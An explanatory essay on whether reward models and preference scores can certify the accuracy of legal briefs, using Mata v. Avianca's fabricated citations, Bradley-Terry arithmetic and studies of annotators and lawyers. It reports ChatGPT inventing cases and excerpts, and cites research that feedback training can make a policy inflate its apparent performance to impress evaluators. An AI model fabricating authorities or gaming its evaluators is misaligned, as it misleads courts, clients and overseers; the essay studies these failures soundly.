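# What reward models can and cannot certify about the accuracy of legal text

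## What is a reward model, and what would certifying accuracy mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers usually train one on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. They call this preference tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Developers need a proxy because people cannot judge every answer the language model writes in training.

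Lawyers now use language models to draft briefs, memos and contracts, and some of the models' errors reach court. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, which tracks decisions that deal with AI-invented material, listed 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. Whether a high score from a reward model could certify the facts and the law in such a document depends on what goes into the score and what certification would require.

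### One request, from draft to tuned model

The lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* provides a suitable example of a request. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted legal authority for the view that a bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to claims against a bankrupt company, had paused the two-year period. One of them asked ChatGPT, which fabricated cases. In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the lawyers and their firm, and his opinion explains what was wrong with some of the false citations, one at a time.

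Suppose a developer gives the same request to a language model in training, asking for one paragraph of a brief that cites two cases and argues that the stay suspends the time limit. The model has already gone through instruction tuning, which uses example answers to teach it to respond to requests. It writes two drafts.

The first draft is fluent and cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), and *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999). Neither case exists; both come from the Mata filing. The second draft is clumsier and cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), and *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000). Both cases are real, but according to Castel, *Zicherman* concerns damages after a relative's death, *Rimstat* concerns sanctions for attorney misconduct, and neither discusses the bankruptcy stay.

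An annotator now compares the drafts, perhaps on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or on an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers generally discard the degree of preference and keep only which draft won. Here the annotator picks the first draft because it reads well and its cases seem relevant. Peter LoDuca, the lawyer who signed the real filing but didn't write it, checked about as much. He told the court that he "was basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he read none of the cited cases.

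So the training data gain one more preference for a paragraph that cites two invented authorities, though the annotator has broken no rule. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every alternative is wrong. Lambert adds that models can still learn from such pairs, and that is true for clarity or tone. But a model will learn nothing from this pair about which cases exist, or will learn something false.

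The developer then trains the reward model on many thousands of choices until it tends to give the chosen answer the higher score. After that, the developer can use the scores to tune the language model, called the policy. The simplest method Lambert describes in *Lecture 2* is rejection sampling, in which the policy generates ten to thirty or more answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy further on the best. Reinforcement learning more directly shifts the policy toward answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Under either method, whatever the annotator knew or looked up reaches the policy only through the score.

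### Three forms of reward model

The classic reward model is a language model with a small added output layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. In training, developers use the scores for rejection sampling or reinforcement learning. They can also use them to choose among finished drafts. For example, a law firm's software could generate sixteen versions of the paragraph and show the lawyer only the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and it leaves the model that writes the drafts unchanged.

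A related model, the outcome reward model, is trained on single answers labelled right or wrong, and it outputs a probability that an answer is correct. Outcome reward models were developed for school mathematics, where labels are easy to obtain. A legal brief has no answer key, although a probability of correctness sounds much closer to what a lawyer wants. Training an ordinary reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect answers does not produce an outcome reward model. Lambert notes that the result is still a preference model, which has learned to compare answers.

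In the second form, a general language model acts as the judge. The developer gives it the request, two drafts and written instructions, and it answers A, B or tie. A widely copied prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench lists accuracy as one of six factors, alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, but gives the judge no way to look anything up. Developers use such judges instead of people to label training pairs, and also use them to choose among drafts. Lambert reports that judges tend to score below trained reward models on the standard tests. But on legal text, *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of mostly Chinese law, found that the strongest general models outscored every trained reward model it tested.

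The third form has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the first relative to the second. The tuned policy still provides an implicit reward. A draft's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the tuned policy gives it and the probability the starting model gave it, times a constant. ZeroEntropy's *Reward Modeling*, a vendor's explainer, describes the policy as itself the reward model, up to a constant. A developer can use this score to rank drafts, though DPO's main attraction is saving a stage of training. For the Mata paragraph, DPO would still raise the probability of the draft with the invented cases, because the annotator chose it.

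### What a legal text has to get right

A case citation shows where to find a decision. Salisbury University's library guide labels the parts of a real one, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994). The parties' names come first, followed by the volume (60), the reporter (F.3d, the third series of the *Federal Reporter*), and the page where the case begins (913). A reporter is a published series of decisions. The second page number, 915, is the pinpoint, the page that supports the statement for which the case is cited. The court and year are in parentheses.

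Readers use all this to find the source and, as the Claremont Colleges Library explains, to gauge how much weight it carries and how directly it supports the point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, sorted the citations in a set of court opinions and a set of briefs and found that about seven in ten directly supported a legal rule. The rest traced a case's history or gave background, often after a signal such as "see also" or "but see".

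A citation that offers direct support can fail in six ways, roughly in order of how hard the failure is to detect.

The cited authority has to exist. *Varghese* fails this requirement, since the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that supposedly decided it, confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

The case name and the reference in a citation must belong to the same case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a number from the legal database Westlaw that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A database lookup exposes both this error and the first, and both count as fabricated citations.

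Quotations have to be exact, and their pinpoint citations have to give the right page. A plaintiff suing the games company Take-Two attributed a line about courts' power "to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO*, but Liu and colleagues report that the line is not in the decision. In one of Verma's test items, the quoted words are on page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos, but the altered citation points to page 371, which discusses competition between Atlantic City hotels.

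The authority has to support the statement. *Rimstat*, in the second draft above, is a real case with a correct reference, but it doesn't support the statement, so it is a misrepresented authority. Subtler misrepresentations involve the holding, which is the point of law the court decided. A cited page can discuss the right doctrine but come from a dissent, as in another of Verma's items.

A cited authority must still be good law, and its weight depends on which court is hearing the case. For forty years lawyers cited *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) for the rule that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, so a brief that relies on it today can have every word and number correct and still misstate the law. Mata's case was before a federal trial court in New York, which must follow the Second Circuit.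 If *Varghese* had been a real Eleventh Circuit decision, it would have been persuasive authority, which the judge may consider but need not follow. Legal databases mark some of these limits. Westlaw's copy of *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, has a yellow flag and a note that a Wyoming federal court distinguished it in February 2025. This means the later court explained why the decision did not govern the case before it.

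Last, the law has to fit the facts. A lawyer might cite *Mata* to demand the same sanction against an opponent who admitted a fabricated citation the day it came to light. The case exists and the quotations may be accurate, but Castel found bad faith in that case and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth early. The facts can also be false. Charlotin's entry for a 2023 mortgage case in Maine lists a misrepresented exhibit or submission alongside two fabricated authorities.

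Researchers have measured the earlier items on this list far more than the later ones. The five error types of Liu and colleagues are the non-existent case, the mismatched name, the wrong page, the misquotation and the misrepresented holding. Outdated law and misapplied law have no categories of their own. This gap is understandable, because a test-maker would struggle to write down the right answer when two competent lawyers can disagree in good faith about whether a precedent fits the facts, as they do in much litigation.

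### Four conditions for certifying

From here on, certifying a text means stating that it is accurate, with a known error rate and on a basis that others can check. This working standard has no legal force. It has four conditions, and a check may meet them for one kind of accuracy but not another.

Certification has to assess the document itself, not just rank it above another draft. In the Mata example, both drafts would have misled the court, yet one would still have ranked higher on a scale without ties. An outcome reward model at least produces the right type of output, a probability for a single text.

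Certifying accuracy requires knowing how often the check misses an error and how often it flags something sound, on texts of the same kind. Verma measured both rates by corrupting real citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99.2% of the citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case, but only 36.5% of those where just the pinpoint page was wrong. It also flagged 4.1% of valid citations. On briefs it caught 54.0% of the wrong pages, so a rate from one type of document does not carry over to another.

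Suppose 5% of citations give the wrong page. At the court-opinion rates, about 3.4% of the citations that pass the check would still be wrong, so the check barely helps. If the 5% cited unrelated cases instead, fewer than one in two thousand of those that pass would be wrong, which comes close to certifying that the cited case is related. These rates also depend on the accuracy of Verma's labels. On small samples, legal analysts agreed with those labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

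A checker's error rate on ordinary drafts may not hold for drafts that a policy has learned to write because they pass. Training a policy against the checker just described would discourage invented cases but do almost nothing to correct wrong page numbers. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls a reward model's accuracy on test pairs "a proxy for a proxy", and warns that over-optimisation amplifies the biases in preference data. Best-of-N sampling has a milder form of the same problem, since a draft may rank first because of a scoring error.

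Certifying accuracy requires a basis that others can inspect, because lawyers answer for what they file and a bare number gives them nothing to look up. A written explanation is not enough either. Verma found that in roughly two-thirds of the undetected wrong-page errors, the explanation asserted that the cited page expressly stated the point, or something similar. Where the paragraph under review contained a verbatim quotation and GPT-5 had passed the citation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. The basis must also come from outside the system being tested. When the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

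## What does a preference score measure?

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It suits sports leagues, where each team has some underlying strength and the stronger team usually wins. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, ranks the models in the same way. In a reward model the competitors are drafts, and an annotator's choice decides each match:

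P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of draft A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Drafts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring draft a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 points 88%, and a lead of 4 points 98%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 2-point lead means odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1.

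Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. For each comparison it reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen draft leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. In the second case, training pushes the two scores about seven times as hard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

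### A score without a zero

A single score has no fixed meaning. Add any constant C to every score for one prompt:

(r(A) + C) − (r(B) + C) = r(A) − r(B)

The loss depends only on this difference, so it stays the same.

The constant C can take a different value for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this a well-known under-specification of such models and shows that it doesn't affect tuning, because two reward functions that differ only by such a constant lead to the same best policy. Developers therefore have little reason to set C to a particular value.

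The constant matters to a lawyer who has only one draft. Suppose a reward model gives one paragraph of the Mata brief 5 points and another 3. Both paragraphs may cite only invented cases, or both may cite only real and relevant ones. In either case, the predicted preference for the first is 88%, and it would still be 88% if the scores were −40 and −42. So the scores have no built-in cut-off between accurate and inaccurate drafts. Adding a constant to every score could move both paragraphs across any cut-off without making the model fit its training data any worse.

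Developers often shift the scores to average zero over the training data, as Rafailov and colleagues mention, but a score of zero then marks a typical training answer, which may be true or false. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* for also comparing answers to different prompts. Enough of these comparisons would put all prompts on one scale, leaving undetermined only a single constant added to every score. A law firm could then rank last week's memo against today's brief, but the scores still wouldn't show whether either was accurate.

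DPO's implicit reward has the same limit. For a draft y and a prompt x, Rafailov and colleagues derive it as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where π refers to the tuned policy, π₀ to the starting model, and β sets how closely tuning holds the one to the other. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so the last term cancels when one draft's reward is subtracted from another's, just as C does. DPO leaves the term out.

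This gives the score a zero, but not one that is useful to lawyers. A draft scores zero when the tuned policy is exactly as likely to write it as the starting model was, so a positive score means only that tuning made the draft more likely. Take β = 0.1, and suppose tuning made the paragraph that cites *Varghese* e²⁰ (about 485 million) times more likely but did not change the probability of the competing draft. Over a paragraph of 150 tokens (word fragments), that is an increase of roughly 14% per token. The scores are then 2 and 0, and the implied preference is again 88%.

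### When annotators miss the error

Accurate drafts don't always rank above inaccurate ones, because a single score reflects everything that influences an annotator's choice. Lambert lists honesty, helpfulness, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's culture and the interface that presented the drafts. The score's lack of a zero point therefore matters more than it would if accurate drafts always ranked higher.

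Suppose annotators compare an accurate but plain draft with a polished one that cites a false authority. In a share d of comparisons they notice the false authority and choose the accurate draft. In the rest they judge by the writing and choose the polished draft 80% of the time. Then

P(accurate wins) = d + 0.2(1 − d)

Suppose annotators notice the false draft's error in 30% of comparisons and always choose the accurate draft when they do. When they miss the error, they choose the accurate draft only 20% of the time. The accurate draft then wins 44% of comparisons (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44). The false draft wins the other 56%, and a reward model that fits these choices will score it 0.24 points higher. The two drafts would win equally often if annotators noticed the error in 37.5% of comparisons.

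| Share of comparisons in which annotators notice the error (d) | Accurate draft wins | Accurate draft's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |
| 10% | 28% | −0.94 |
| 30% | 44% | −0.24 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 68% | +0.75 |
| 90% | 92% | +2.44 |

The 80% is an assumption. If annotators who miss the error choose the polished draft with probability q > 1/2, the break-even point is 1 − 1/(2q). That is 17% for q = 0.6 and 44% for q = 0.9, and it never exceeds 50%. How often annotators notice errors in legal text has to be measured.

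The arithmetic also assumes that the same two drafts are compared repeatedly. But as Sun and colleagues point out, annotators usually compare a given answer only once, and the reward model has to generalise from features of the text. The percentages therefore apply to a type of pair, not to two particular drafts. After training on many pairs of a polished false draft and a plain accurate one, the reward model will have learned to give polish more weight than whatever distinguishes the accurate draft.

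### Noise and bias

Annotators also make random mistakes, which the Bradley-Terry formula handles well. Sun and colleagues explain that the formula assumes each draft has a fixed true value, every annotator misjudges both drafts somewhat, and the difference between the two errors is an independent random draw from a distribution centred on zero. Such errors favour each draft equally often, so they cancel out as labels accumulate.

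Collecting more preference labels reduces random error but does not correct bias in the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators choose the accurate draft 60% of the time and make random mistakes otherwise. The false draft would be ahead only about 2% of the time after 100 comparisons, and practically never after 10,000. The annotators in the worked example choose the accurate draft only 44% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the accurate draft would still be ahead by chance about 10% of the time, but after 10,000 the false draft would be practically certain to rank higher.

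Pooling several annotators doesn't help either. If five annotators judge each pair independently, the majority prefers the accurate draft 39% of the time, compared with 44% for a single annotator.

Cleaning the labels can have a similar effect. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) generally collected three to five judgements per pair. They kept the three most similar and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and to 0.88 after they dropped near-ties. This is a sensible way to remove careless labels. But if four annotators prefer the polished *Varghese* draft and the fifth looks up the case and marks the draft much worse, the procedure discards the fifth annotator's judgement.

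Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the formula:

log-odds of choosing A = default lean + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

The default lean includes, for example, a taste for a familiar format. In this model, annotators can split evenly because two drafts are about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because a large difference takes effort to see, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". Bradley-Terry treats both as a small difference in quality. At d = 0.375 in the worked example, the labels look the same as they would for two equally good drafts, even though one of the drafts being compared cites a false authority.

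More labels help when annotators pay little attention but have no default lean. Xing shows that the number needed grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it, and at zero attention no number of labels is enough.

A bias that annotators share is a worse problem. If it gives each draft a fixed bonus and attention is even, the Bradley-Terry formula fits the choices exactly, with the bonus built into the scores, so no test of fit can detect it. A false draft then ranks above an accurate one whenever its bonus exceeds the part of the true difference that annotators notice. Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate true value, attention and bias, so training a larger reward model on the same kind of labels doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

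Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators rank each pair correctly. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, so the fitted scores rank B first.

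This problem shows up as inconsistent win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the formula implies that A should beat C about 92% of the time. Xing looked for departures from this pattern in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but modest, and Xing cautions that pooling votes from many people and prompts could also produce it. For legal text, a shared bias toward confident, well-formatted prose is a greater worry because it may not produce any inconsistency.

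*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training on feedback from evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. It proves that, under certain conditions, this training always yields a policy that inflates its apparent performance, puts effort into impressing the evaluators, or both. In some realistic cases, the feedback leaves the true reward ambiguous even when the developer knows what the evaluators couldn't see and corrects for it.

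### What the score can carry

A reward model can still learn accuracy where annotators notice errors. In the worked example, if both drafts are equally polished, the accurate one wins 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of comparisons and scores 0.62 points higher. Between two equally accurate drafts, the polished one scores 1.39 points higher. So at d = 0.3 accuracy raises the score, but less than polish does. At d = 0.9 accuracy adds more than polish, and the plain accurate draft comfortably beats the polished false one.

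The reward model must also detect the error from the text it is given. If an annotator looks up *Varghese* and rejects the draft, the model may learn something about that case name, or about how invented citations tend to read, but it still can't look up cases in a database as the annotator did.

Mistakes in mathematics and programming are easier to detect because they are often visible in the answer. The best model from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose the correct solution in about 98% of the mathematics and coding pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They trained it on fewer than 7,000 general-purpose preference pairs, so much of this ability probably came from the large Llama model they started with. Even so, a preference score can track correctness closely under these conditions.

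The size of one answer's lead over another in score can also be a useful measure of confidence. *WildReward* (2026) converts leads into probabilities by fitting a curve on half of a test set and checking it on the other half. Its leads were reliable enough to filter out uncertain predictions. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests calibration on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and the task is to pick the correct one. Both papers measure confidence that an answer is the best of those available. The probabilities for four answers must add up to 100%, so at least one answer gets 25% or more even if all four cite invented cases.

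*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration layer wherever an application needs a real probability. To estimate the probability that a brief is accurate, this layer would need examples of accurate and inaccurate briefs, labeled by someone who had checked them.

### Attempts at an absolute score

One way to give a preference score the zero point it lacks is to let annotators reject every draft. Rho and Lee (2025) do this in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. Their score is the log-odds that an annotator accepts a draft rather than rejecting all of them, so a draft that scores above zero is acceptable. They tested the idea on the sentiment of film reviews. With ordinary best-of-N sampling, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Their method cut such failures by 70%.

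A score whose zero separated acceptable drafts from unacceptable ones would help legal software, which could then return nothing instead of the least bad of sixteen drafts. But the zero depends on which drafts annotators accept, and an annotator who doesn't notice that the case *Varghese* is invented will accept a draft that cites it. Few datasets record rejections in a usable way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* offered annotators the option "Neither response is valid" but excluded those labels before training.

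A developer can instead measure each draft against a reference answer. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call an answer good if annotators would prefer it to the reference. For harmlessness, their reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sample 64 answers from the model and set zero at the 85th percentile of their scores. A draft above zero therefore scores higher than most of what the model would write. If most of the 64 answers cite invented cases, the one at the 85th percentile may cite them too.

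Ratings of single answers look closer to what a lawyer needs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the earlier dataset that *HelpSteer2-Preference* extends, annotators grade correctness from 0 to 4, and the top grade requires an answer free of false, misleading or hallucinated information. An annotator can give both Mata drafts a 0, which isn't possible when only choosing between them. Annotators who couldn't verify key information can also tick a "Not confident/Unsure" box, which makes it possible to distinguish "I found no error" from "I couldn't check", a crucial difference for legal citations.

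A rating's accuracy depends on how well the annotator checks the draft. Suppose a draft cites a false authority, and annotators miss it 70% of the time and mark the draft correct. A model that learns to predict these labels perfectly will be calibrated to the labels, but it will give the draft a 70% probability of being correct even though the draft is certainly false.

Ratings and choices also contain much the same information. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both for the same answers, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, one trained on the preferences scored 92.7, and one trained on ratings of all five qualities, including correctness, scored 92.4.

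Rating each quality separately at least gives accuracy its own score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one model to produce both an ordinary preference score and ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Training the two together improved both and made the preference score harder to exploit. The main limit is the supply of good labels, because language models often produce poor ones and human labels are hard to collect in quantity. In one test, adding a separately trained quality-rating model to an ordinary preference model gave worse results than using the preference model alone.

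Someone also has to combine the ratings, and simply adding them lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give a numerical example that fits accuracy and readability. One draft has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality. Another has a 45% chance on accuracy and 99% on readability. Each draft's raw scores add up to 4.39. After a transformation that makes the sum behave like a logical "and", the first draft has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities and the second has a 45% chance. The method assumes that judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given draft, which is false if an annotator trusts the legal content because they like the prose.

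In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) compare answers without adding up scores. They had a language model label answers about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, for faithfulness to the retrieved sources, correctness and completeness. They added correctness because an answer can follow its sources and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. Two answers are compared on these qualities in that order, and the first difference decides which one wins, so greater completeness can't make up for a wrong conclusion. But the training data still consists of pairs and excludes ties, so it omits comparisons between answers with the same failings. Only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons remained.

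*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over a draft's quality, and shows that Bradley-Terry is a special case of this method. A wide distribution could be a reason to send a draft to a lawyer for review. But a model that learns its uncertainty from labels will tend to produce the narrowest distributions where the labels agree. If nearly every annotator misses a well-made fabrication, the distribution can be narrow and centred on a high score.

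## Can annotators see legal errors?

In the worked example, the accurate draft wins most of its comparisons only if annotators notice the false authority more than 37.5% of the time. Whether real annotators reach that rate depends on who they are, how long they spend on a draft and what they can look up. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers usually record which text readers preferred and rarely count the errors those readers caught.

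### Lay readers

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked whether people without legal training would act on advice from a language model. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a British legal advice forum. ChatGPT and a UK lawyer with expertise in the area answered each one. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

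In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants did not know who wrote each answer. Their average confidence rating was 7.23 for ChatGPT's answers and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 new participants produced averages of 7.08 and 6.82. The effect sizes, which are the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap across participants, were 0.55 and 0.37. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 71% of these participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second had more confidence in ChatGPT. The 50 people in the first experiment who knew the source rated the two about equally.

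In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the sources apart. If shown one answer from each source, they would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate, so their participants may have preferred the better answers. But in one of their examples, a reader who doesn't know the relevant statute can't tell from the two texts which answer is right. A client asks about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer hedges about which law applies, presuming that the client means section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. ChatGPT keeps the client's name for the law without hedging and describes a different offence, causing an unnecessary obstruction.

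That hedge may count against the lawyer. Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that assertive wording makes annotators less likely to perceive factual errors. Schneiders and colleagues also suspect that decisive language influenced their results, though they didn't test it. Length probably doesn't explain the results, since ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. But ChatGPT's answers were harder to read on a standard index, and participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

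A medical study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), did sort its answers by accuracy. GPT-3, a much older model, answered 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians graded the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. An answer was classed as low if most of its grades were "Maybe" or worse, so the low group includes doubtful advice as well as wrong advice.

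The researchers recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments. In the one closest to an annotator's job, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors'.

These figures allow an estimate of d, the share of errors that annotators notice. If participants would have rejected 5% of answers regardless of accuracy, they noticed something wrong in about 8% of the low-accuracy answers, since 0.95 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.87. The estimate is rough because the two groups of answers dealt with different questions, and because people who see two answers side by side might notice that they conflict. Even so, 8% is well below 37.5%. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but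 that doesn't make the remaining ones easier for a lay person to see, and some training makes them harder to see.

### Law professors

Experts should do better, especially on short questions in their own subject. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen US law professors to test language models as tutors for contracts courses. The professors wrote 40 representative questions and their own answers, then judged 2,918 anonymised comparisons between human and model answers. The models won 75.33% of the time on average and did about as well as the best professor. The professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues'.

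This is good evidence that the models' answers were good. The judges knew the doctrine, so a model that regularly misstated the basic rules of contract would have struggled to win three-quarters of its comparisons. The harm flags support the same conclusion as the preferences, and each flag is an absolute judgement of one answer rather than a comparison with another.

Hiding the source was important too. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, a 2024 experiment with lawyers and law students, participants rated the correctness of the same two documents at 4.69 on average when they were labelled as written by a person and 4.21 when they were labelled as written by AI. In a side-by-side comparison, 35 people favoured the document with the human label, 7 favoured the one with the AI label and 33 favoured neither. In an extra test by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew the source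 also rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while there was no significant difference in the ratings from those who didn't know.

But the professors' preferences are little evidence of whether citations are accurate. A short answer to a student can be excellent without citing any cases, whereas a brief depends on its authorities. A professor who would immediately spot a misstatement about offer and acceptance might still miss an invented Eleventh Circuit decision about bankruptcy stays. Win rates and harm flags don't measure how many cited authorities don't exist or don't support the point.

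Lawyers also have tasks that a tutor doesn't. A student's question usually comes with its facts settled, but a lawyer has to establish them from a file, find the law that applies in the right court, and check that it is still in force. A mistake at any of these stages can produce a memo that still reads well.

Stanford Law School turned the professors' preference into a claim about performance with its headline *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Legal software has had similar publicity, such as the 2024 figure that lawyers preferred a custom case-law model built for the company Harvey 97% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a very large lead of about 3.5 points. But both sets of answers could contain false citations, however large the lead.

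### Practising lawyers and the longer memo

The strongest case for preferences comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of collecting expert opinion. Lawyers either chose the better of two texts or scored each text against a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. The 30 tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set that Harvey owns. One task is to write counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief, and another is to draft a checklist of what must happen before a stock purchase can close.

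The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer read three texts and either compared them in pairs or scored them against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods against a standard of quality that depended on neither, which they built into the texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the texts. For each task, it received the same instructions and document extracts, and only a "quality profile" in the prompt changed. The profile covered analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". A sound evaluation method should rank the three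 levels in that order.

Comparisons matched the intended order much more closely than rubrics did. For each task, Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgements into a ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended order using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 for the reverse order. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

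The 0.908 describes the pooled verdict of many lawyers. A single comparison favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and a single pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling explains the difference. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison has an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling would also strengthen a shared bias, so it matters what the lawyers were responding to.

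Length is one candidate, since the higher-level text was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the excellent texts were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent text and had the model regenerate the weaker one at the same quality setting, but longer than the excellent text by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent text had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new version of the weaker text would have about 2,800.

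| Pair | Judgements | Excellent text preferred when longer | Excellent text preferred when shorter | Estimate for equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 54.6% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 57.0% |

The last column assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changed. If both assumptions hold, about 66% of the excellent texts' original advantage came from their length. This estimate is imprecise, since the remaining share could be anywhere between 6% and 57%.

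This preference doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated texts may have contained more useful analysis than the originals. But the lawyers favoured the higher level about as often when the gap in length was smallest (64%) as when it was largest (66%), which suggests they used a rule of thumb, noticing which text was longer but not by how much.

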